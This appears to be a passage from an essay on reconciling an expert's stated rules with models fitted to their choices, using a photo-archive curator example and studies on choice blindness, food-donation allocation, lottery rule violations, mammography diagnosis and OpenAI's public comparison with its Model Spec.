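
The tutoring study shows how drift can get into the reference answers. Once the two experts agreed on a label, they never revisited it, even when the codebook changed later. Some of the 4,032 test labels may therefore follow standards the experts later dropped, which would lower the measured accuracy of any codebook that reflects their current views.

### Reasons from the same source as the rule

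Suppose the curator keeps A and explains, "It's in better condition, and that matters more to us than local interest." The ruling is evidence for the stated rule, but the explanation adds almost nothing. It restates the curator's belief about how they choose, which the stated weights already express.

Developers of ripple-down rules reached a similar view by watching experts maintain an early medical system. Kang and colleagues write that experts gave justifications for their judgements that changed with the context, and never reported how they had reached those judgements. The method allows for this by applying each reason only to cases that reach the rule it corrects, which limits the damage a poor reason can do.

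People can even justify choices they didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and explain their choice on the next page. Four times for each person, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. When they missed one, their explanations were no shorter than usual and took no longer to write. One person chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other, incorrect answer as specific and accurate. In earlier experiments with photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of swaps when they happened.

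This shows that a fluent, confident reason may not have come before the choice, but not that reasons for real choices are usually false. The participants were judging unfamiliar text that didn't matter to them, and they couldn't see the two answers side by side when they explained themselves. Some of their explanations fitted the answer they had originally chosen. Wu cites research in which people noticed between a third and half of the swaps when the subject was their own moral or political attitudes. In the study of rental homes by Morris and colleagues, people described their own weights fairly well straight after choosing.

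The archive can improve its chances by asking for the reason immediately, with both photographs still on the screen and the stated rule out of sight. "What would have to be different about B for you to keep it?" is a better question than "Why did you keep A?", because it's harder to answer by reciting the rule. If the curator replies that B would have to be fit to scan, the archive has a claim it can test. This new information is more useful than a restatement of the weights, though the curator could also have made it up.

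### Predicting fresh rulings

A reason is worth adding to the rule if it predicts rulings that weren't used to produce it. The person testing it first writes the reason as a rule that gives a definite answer, then looks for pairs where that answer differs from the existing models' predictions. Both steps have to come before the curator rules on those pairs, because a vague reason is easy to reinterpret once the rulings are known.

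For the scanning threshold, ten pairs could resemble J and M, where both photographs can be scanned and one is much better preserved but slightly less interesting. Another ten could resemble A and B, where the more interesting photograph is too damaged to scan. Suppose the curator rules as follows.

| Kind of pair | Threshold keeps | Stated weights keep | Fitted weights keep | Curator's rulings |
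|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten like J, M | The more interesting | The better preserved | The more interesting | More interesting 9, better preserved 1 |
| Ten like A, B | The better preserved | The better preserved | The more interesting | Better preserved 8, more interesting 2 |
| Correct predictions out of 20 | 17 | 9 | 11 | |

The threshold predicts 17 of the 20 rulings. If the pairs have the same proportions as J, M and A, B, no weighted sum of condition and local interest can predict more than 11, because pairs like J and M require a high weight on local interest and pairs like A and B require a low one. The archive can therefore conclude that the curator's remark about scanning was not just a colourful description of a set of weights. With only 20 pairs, the threshold's true success rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%, so the rule may still be missing other exceptions.

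A curator who remembers giving the reason might follow it out of consistency, and the test would then confirm a rule that the curator had only just adopted. Mixing the 20 pairs with others and waiting a week or more will help, but rulings that the curator gave before stating the reason are better. The test labels in the tutoring study had this advantage, since the experts had settled them before they wrote any reasons for the researchers. The archive can first check the reason against the 120 blind rulings from the measurement of the accuracy gap, which takes none of the curator's time. If those include too few pairs of the right kind, fresh pairs are still necessary.

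If the curator has offered five reasons, one may do well on 20 pairs by luck, so the best one needs to be tested on a second set of pairs. The archive can also ask a colleague to guess the rule from the same rulings, without seeing the curator's explanations. If the colleague's guess predicts the fresh rulings just as well, the rulings already contained the useful information, and the archive can stop asking the curator to write reasons for the rest.

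## Settling conflicts between the expert's rules and choices

If the curator's ruling on a disputed pair goes against the stated weights, the archive could change the weights. But the curator may look at the rule again and decide the ruling was the mistake, or may want to keep both. Few studies have shown people a model of their rules beside a model of their choices and asked which to keep.

### The food-donation study

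The closest documented case is Lee and colleagues' project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend which organisation should get each load. Its staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations each compared 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as travel time, local poverty and the weeks since the last donation. A program fitted a choice-derived model to each person's answers. In a later session, participants wrote their own scoring rule by giving points to the same features, tried it on a few pairs and adjusted it.

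Fifteen participants completed the whole process. They all answered the same 50 new comparisons before the session in which they compared their two models. In that session, a researcher showed them graphs of both models, labeled X and Y, and went through every comparison on which the models differed from each other or from the participant, working out on paper how each model had scored the options. Participants learned which model was which only after picking the one that better represented their thinking.

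Ten of the 15 chose the choice-derived model. The table shows the share of the 50 new answers that each model predicted. One staff member, F1, chose the choice-derived model but did not answer enough comparisons to appear in the table.

| Participant | Choice-derived model | Rule-derived model |
|---|---|---|
| Donor D2 | 86% | 68% |
| Donor D4 | 78% | 68% |
| Staff F2 | 92% | 68% |
| Staff F3 | 92% | 86% |
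| Recipient R1 | 90% | 80% |
| Recipient R2 | 90% | 76% |
| Recipient R3 | 78% | 70% |
| Recipient R5 | 94% | 92% |
| Recipient R7 | 74% | 74% |
| Volunteer V1 | 90% | 76% |
| Volunteer V3 | 92% | 82% |
| Volunteers V4 (a couple) | 78% | 82% |
| Volunteer V5 | 56% | 80% |
| Volunteer V6 | 68% | 88% |

The choice-derived model was more accurate for ten of these 14, with an average of 83% compared with 78% for the other model. Each comparison counts for two percentage points, so R5's two models differ by a single answer. V5's choice-derived model got 28 of 50 right, which is hardly better than guessing.

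Many participants had built their choice-derived model last, so we can't conclude that choices are a better guide than rules. Thirteen people answered another 50 to 100 comparisons after writing their rule, to retrain the model. V1 had at first favoured small organisations in some comparisons and large ones in others, then decided while writing the rule that size shouldn't matter, and answered the new comparisons with that in mind. For participants like V1, the choice-derived model therefore partly reflects the rule.

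The test also favored the choice-derived model, because the 50 new answers were the same kind of choices it had been trained on. The names X and Y may have done little to hide which was which, because the graphs showed many of the written rules rising in steps and the fitted models as straight lines.

R2, who directs a shelter and food pantry, kept his rule although it predicted 38 of his 50 answers and the other model predicted 45. He thought policy should come from principles instead of case-by-case decisions, and he trusted neither his comparisons nor a model built from them. Higher accuracy could not have resolved his objection, because accuracy here means agreement with the answers he distrusted. But his position commits him to accepting the rule's result in cases like the 12 where he had chosen otherwise.

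The other four people who kept their rules did so because they felt that the fitted model had learned things they disagreed with or gave weight to things that didn't matter. For example, a linear model could score larger organisations steadily higher even when the participant didn't want that.

F3, a manager at the charity, wrote a rule that favoured poor areas, but her choices favoured short journeys. She said that she had been thinking of ideal matches when she wrote the rule, and that the comparisons had reminded her of daily operations. She chose the model derived from her choices over the one based on her rule because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice, though she liked how the rule pushed her to think beyond operations. The charity can therefore use the choice-derived model on her behalf, but her rule may still be an accurate account of what she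 values.

F3's conflict may have rested partly on a question of fact. Staff commonly assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' own models varied widely, and F2 began to doubt the assumption after seeing them. Lee and colleagues also combined everyone's models into an algorithm and ran it on 1,760 past donations. It sent food to poorer areas than the staff had (a median poverty rate of 21.6% against 18.3%), and the median distance was slightly shorter (5.5 miles against 6.15). It's worth checking how often the cases force a choice between two values before asking an expert to choose between them.

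### People who broke a rule they had endorsed

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran a more controlled test with 110 people, most of them students. Participants first decided whether to adopt each of six rules for choosing consistently between lotteries. An adopted rule could later determine a choice that affected their pay, so they had a reason to answer sincerely. About 85% adopted any given rule. They then made 33 lottery choices, many of them designed to tempt people into breaking the rules.

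Adopting a rule did not make people follow it. People who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not adopted it, a difference that could easily be chance. An expert may likewise state a rule sincerely and still not follow it.

In the last stage, the screen showed each broken rule beside the choices that broke it. People could change a choice, give up the rule, do both, or do neither.

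| Rule | Violations | Changed the choice | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an option you didn't pick shouldn't change your pick | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Mixing the same third lottery into both options shouldn't change your pick | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
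| Replacing that shared third lottery shouldn't change your pick | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Give the same answer to the same question | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The same rules reversed | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining few percent, people changed both, or changed a choice in a way that still broke the rule. The overall figures depend heavily on which rules had the most questions. If all six rules counted equally, people would have changed the choice in 57% of violations and given up the rule in 7%.

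To check for obedience, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule, which they designed to be unattractive (last row of the table). For example, one reversed rule was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. About one person in ten adopted any given reversed rule. When people's choices broke a reversed rule they had adopted, they changed the choices to follow it in 20% of cases. Some of the 47% therefore probably reflects a habit of going along with any rule on the screen.

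In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) checked these results. The original analysis had treated every violation as independent, which gave extra weight to people who broke many rules. Bayle and colleagues corrected for this and looked at each rule separately. People were reliably more willing to change a choice to fit the real rule than to fit its reverse for only two rules: the one about removed options and the one about preferring A to C. The other four results are inconclusive rather than negative. For example, people broke the reversed version of "same question, same answer" only seven times, too few for a useful comparison.

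Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using only the rule about removed options. People who had adopted and broken it corrected an average of 21% of their violations by changing a choice, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. The effect persisted but was much smaller than in the laboratory, where the figures were 71% and 17%. About half of the online participants also adopted the reversed rule, which suggests that many of them were confused or not reading closely.

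An older experiment suggested otherwise. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people gambles that tend to produce violations of the rule about mixing in a third lottery, then showed them arguments for and against what they had chosen. Few people changed their answers. Bayle and colleagues cite two large studies from 2024 and 2025 that found the same. The conflict is smaller than it appears, because the rule about mixing is one of the four for which Nielsen and Rehbeck's effect does not hold up. The methods also differed, since Slovic and Tversky's participants read someone else's argument about a particular gamble, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's saw a general rule they had adopted themselves.

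The curator is closer to the second group, having stated the rule. But people have much less reason to stick to "condition counts for 30 points" than to "give the same answer to the same question". A curator may give up a weight far more readily than these people gave up a principle of logic, so the ratio of 47 to 13 doesn't predict what will happen at the archive.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct a violation of a rule only when the rule is simple enough for them to see what went wrong. If that is right, the screen should show the curator how the weights produced the two scores and which feature made the difference, not just list the weights.

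### Truer or only more consistent

Nielsen and Rehbeck argue that people's revised answers are better evidence of what they want, because people revise after seeing the rule, their choices and the conflict between the two. That is reasonable, but someone who dislikes appearing inconsistent would also revise, and the new answer would then be more consistent but no better as evidence of what they want.

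One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's results should make us cautious about assuming that people move towards a rule simply because they see the problem more clearly. In an online version with 500 people and only the rule about mixing, participants also took a test of whether they stop to check an intuitive answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of cases and gave up the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27% of cases and gave up the rule in 30%. If the assumption were right, we would expect the more reflective people to move towards the rule more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that the result is only a correlation and has several possible explanations. One participant wrote that the inconsistent choices had been the hardest to make, which suggests that some people use a rule as a tie-breaker when they have no strong preference.

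Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tested the question more directly by asking 596 students to make hypothetical retirement investments, with mathematically identical versions of the same choice presented in different ways. When a student's answers to two versions differed, the screen showed both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. The student could keep both answers, change either one or swap them. As a placebo, the researchers also showed pairs of answers that were already consistent. Among the 237 students who repeated the exercise two to four weeks later, 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs were revised but only 1.9% of the placebos, so the offer of a second chance alone explains few of the revisions.

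The second session helps test whether revision brings people closer to a settled preference or only makes their answers more consistent. If it brings them closer, their revised answers should match across the two sessions better than their first answers did. Agreement between sessions was only slightly higher for revised answers (72.2%) than for first answers (68.1%), while the rate of inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. Revision therefore removed nearly two-thirds of the inconsistency but only about an eighth of the disagreement between sessions. Most students faced different sums of money the second time, which would lower both agreement figures, but the gain was similar among those who faced the same sums (72.5% to 77.7%).

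The students' reasons suggest the same mixture. When they revised, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the principle behind the revision. The difference matters for an archive, because a mistake means that the curator's old choice was wrong when it was made, while a changed preference means that the choice was right then but has since gone out of date. In that case, other choices from the same period may be out of date too.

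Students did not come to accept one of the principles, which holds that people should make the same choice at a later stage whether or not they had to turn down a safe option to reach it. Their inconsistency rate was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. So people do not revise everything that others point out, and an exception that survives several rounds of questioning deserves some respect.

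A revised answer deserves more trust than the original if the curator gives it again weeks later, without seeing the rule, and if the revised rule predicts new rulings. Until then, the archive should store both answers. It should also settle only a few disputes at a sitting, because a curator who answers "leave both" late in the day may only be tired. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 40% at the last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where declining a rule cost a dollar, which led to more adopted rules and more conflicts, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

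### When both models lack the same thing

Both models can also lack something that the expert uses, as a long project on breast cancer diagnosis illustrates. In *Consistent knowledge discovery in medical diagnosis*, Kovalerchuk, Vityaev and Ruiz (2000) set out to find and remove contradictions between a radiologist's rules and rules learned from patient records. *Probabilistic Dynamic Logic of Phenomena and Cognition* (Vityaev, Kovalerchuk and colleagues, 2011) explains how they obtained both sets of rules.

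The radiologist's rules used 11 yes-or-no features of a mammogram, most of them about calcifications, which are small deposits of calcium. These features make 2,048 possible cases, far too many to ask about. The researchers reduced the number of questions in two ways. First, the radiologist grouped eight of the features under two summary questions, one about the amount and volume of calcifications and the other about their shape and density. Second, he agreed that adding a suspicious feature could never make a suspicious case harmless. If he called a case cancer, the program could mark every case with the same suspicious features and more as cancer without asking him. The top level took 13 questions, shape and density took 12, and amount and volume took at most eight, for a total of at most 33.

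For the second set, a program searched 156 real cases for statistically reliable rules. The rules gave a diagnosis in 134 cases and were right in 86% of those. The researchers then asked the radiologist about some of the learned rules. One classed a case as malignant if it had more than 30 calcifications, a volume above five cubic centimetres and moderate density. It had made no errors on the test cases, but he said he "would consider it risky". That fits his own rules, in which a suspicious amount and volume indicate cancer only if something else is suspicious too, and density alone does not make the shape and density suspicious. He said he would trust two other learned rules.

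Both the expert's rules and the learned rules can use only the features that someone chose to include, and Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, point out that a clinician's judgement can rest on knowledge that nobody has written down. Suppose the rules extracted from the radiologist matched his diagnosis in 18 of 30 new cases, and the other 12 depended on features outside the original 11. The published examples of learned rules use only features of calcifications, so they might well lack those features too. If so, asking the radiologist to choose between the two sets of rules on those 12 cases would be pointless. Reweighting the 11 features would be worse, because it would change rules that worked on other cases to fit cases that depend on features the rules don't include.

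The 12 cases would also lower the extracted model's score, from 100% on the 18 cases that its own features can settle to 60% on all 30. A report that gave only the first figure would mislead anyone who planned to use the model on the next patient. With a sample of 30, the real share of cases that need other features could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly 60%.

### Finding the cause

A dispute may come from a misstated rule, a slip, too few choices, a model of the wrong form, a missing feature or a real conflict, and each needs a different repair. Four requests to the curator are usually enough to identify the cause, but checking the catalogue entries for typing errors should come first.

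1. **Repeat the case blind.** Show the same pair again at least a week later, mixed with others.
2. **Vary one feature.** Change a single score of one photograph and ask again, still blind.
3. **Ask for a missing fact.** Find out whether the curator used, or would like to know, anything that the catalogue doesn't record. If so, ask for a ruling with the fact as it is and another with it reversed.
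4. **Show the rule text.** Put the rule, its arithmetic and the curator's ruling side by side. Offer four answers in random order, which are to change the ruling, change the rule, change both or leave both.

The rule text comes last because it is the only one of the four that shows the curator one side of the dispute. An answer given after seeing it may reflect considered judgement or deference to the rule, and the earlier blind answers help to tell which. It also helps to include a few placebo cases, in which the ruling already fits the rule. If the curator revises those too, the other revisions are weak evidence of considered judgement.

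Repeating the case is cheap and rules out a good deal. If the curator slips on 8% of rulings, as in the earlier estimate, then a single ruling has an 8% chance of being a slip. If two rulings agree, the chance that both are slips is

0.08² / (0.08² + 0.92²) ≈ 0.0075

or less than 1%, provided the slips are independent.

The mistake may also be in the recorded choices rather than the new ruling. To find it, the archive can refit the choice-derived model with one recorded choice left out at a time, then ask the expert again about the choices whose omission most shrinks the model's margin on the disputed pair. Re-examining only choices that count against the stated rule would repeat the error of discrepant analysis, so the archive should also re-examine some that support it.

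The request for a missing fact has a parallel in content moderation. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models apply social media rules to posts with pictures. The same picture may be acceptable for medical teaching but not otherwise, so the study's experts marked such a post "underdetermined" and gave no verdict until they knew its purpose or audience. The best of ten models scored only 64.5 out of 100 at telling these posts from ones that were ready for a verdict, which is a good reason to ask the curator rather than a language model whether something is missing.

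The next table matches what the curator does to what the archive should do.

| What happens | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes on the repeat, and the curator calls one answer a mistake | A slip | Drop the mistaken choice and refit |
| The answer keeps changing, and the curator can't say which is right | A near tie or an unsettled view | Record the case as unsettled |
| The answer is stable and fits the rule, and the fitted margin was small or uncertain | Too few choices | Add the ruling to the record and refit |
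| A small change in one feature reverses the answer, and neither model predicts it | A model of the wrong form | Refit with a limit or an interaction, and amend the rule to match |
| Reversing an unrecorded fact reverses the answer | A missing feature | Add the feature to both models |
| The answer is stable, and the curator rejects the rule on seeing it | A misstated rule | Amend the rule |
| The curator withdraws the answer on seeing the rule, and still does so in a later blind ruling | A choice the curator disowns | Drop the choice and refit |
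| The curator stands by both | A real conflict | Record the case as unsettled |

A dropped choice is left out when fitting the model but stays in the files with a note of why it was dropped. Blind rulings still count towards the accuracy gap even when dropped. An amended rule still needs testing on new pairs.

An archive should keep its unsettled pairs, because they are examples of the cases that the finished tool should pass to a person. Lu and colleagues instead removed any post that was still ambiguous after expert review, which makes sense for a test that needs correct answers.

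### Three disputes in the archive

In the first dispute, which is the original one, the stated weights favor keeping A, the better-preserved photograph, and the fitted weights favor B, the more interesting one. The curator keeps A, and makes the same choice a week later. The archive then hypothetically raises B's condition from 0.3 to 0.45 and changes nothing else. The stated weights still favor A, now by 0.015, and the fitted weights still favor B. The curator switches from A to B, so neither model explains both choices.

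The 20 test pairs that followed the curator's remark about scanning have already made it unlikely that the switch came from a different weighted sum, in which local interest counted for between 0.75 and 1 times as much as condition. The curator sees the rule and agrees that it should mention scanning. The archive adds a limit of 0.4 to the rule, then adds "fit to scan" to the choice-derived model as a yes-or-no feature and refits the model. It also asks the curator to divide the 100 points again for photographs above the limit, because the curator probably gave condition the original 30 points to exclude photographs unfit to scan.

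The second dispute looks like a win for the stated weights. Photographs N and P are equally rare and both fit to scan.

| Photograph | Rarity | Condition | Local interest | Score, stated weights | Score, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| P | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The curator keeps N both times, as the stated weights predict. When the archive lowers N's condition to 0.6, P scores 0.01 higher under the stated weights, but the curator still keeps N. The new scanning limit doesn't explain this choice either, since both photographs pass it and P is more interesting. When asked whether anything is missing from the catalogue, the curator says the county archive holds a print of P. Without that print, the curator would keep P.

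The stated weights had therefore given the right answer by accident. The fix is to record whether another archive holds a print of each photograph, in the old choices as well as the new ones. If the record contains 60 pairs, someone may have to look up 120 photographs. Refitting the model before that would make it overestimate how much the curator cares about condition. Some pairs on which the two models agreed also need rechecking, because both models will have been wrong wherever the curator's choice depended on whether another print existed.

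In the third dispute, Q is a dull view of the great flood and R is the only known picture of a demolished street. The curator's stated rules include an exception for keeping every photograph of the flood, so the rule-derived model keeps Q. The choice-derived model keeps R, and the curator also chooses R twice. When the archive raises Q's local interest from 0.4 to 0.8, the curator switches to Q. No facts are missing from the case, and the flood seems to add to a photograph's value without guaranteeing that the curator will keep it.

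Then the curator sees the exception in writing and stands by it, because the town gave its flood photographs on the understanding that the archive would keep them all. Yet the curator would still keep R. If the archive pressed for an answer, it would probably get the one the curator thought was expected. The archive instead records the pair as unsettled, leaves it out of the refit, keeps both photographs for now and sends any later pair with a flood photograph to a person. R2 from the food-donation study would presumably have followed the rule here, and F3 the choice. Neither would have made a mistake that more data could reveal. If such pairs become common, the decision should go to whoever is responsible for the archive's promises to the town, who may not be the curator.

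### Public rankings and OpenAI's Model Spec

Who may change the rule matters more when the rules and the choices come from different people. In August 2025 OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, which compared public opinion with its model specification, the Model Spec. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to questions on which values differ. A language model served as the rule-derived model, ranking the same answers by applying the Spec. The two sets of rankings mostly agreed.

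Where the rankings conflicted with the document, OpenAI proposed changes to the document. It adopted some and postponed or rejected others. This is a sensible way to use disputed cases, because OpenAI treated the rankings as reasons to question particular passages, without letting them overrule those passages automatically.

The comparison has three possible causes of error, one more than the archive's. The Spec could be wrong, the public's rankings could be careless, or the language model could have misread a good passage. Asking someone who knows the Spec well to rank the disputed answers would separate misreadings by the model from the other two causes, and should come before any rewriting.

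There is also no one who, like the curator, both wrote the rules and made the choices. The people who ranked the answers had not written the Spec, so disagreeing with it did not make them inconsistent, and showing them the text could only test whether it persuaded them. OpenAI owned the rules and made the final decision. A curator who amends a rule after seeing a conflict is correcting an account of their own judgement, while a company that amends a rule after a survey is deciding how much weight to give other people's judgement, which a count of rulings cannot settle.
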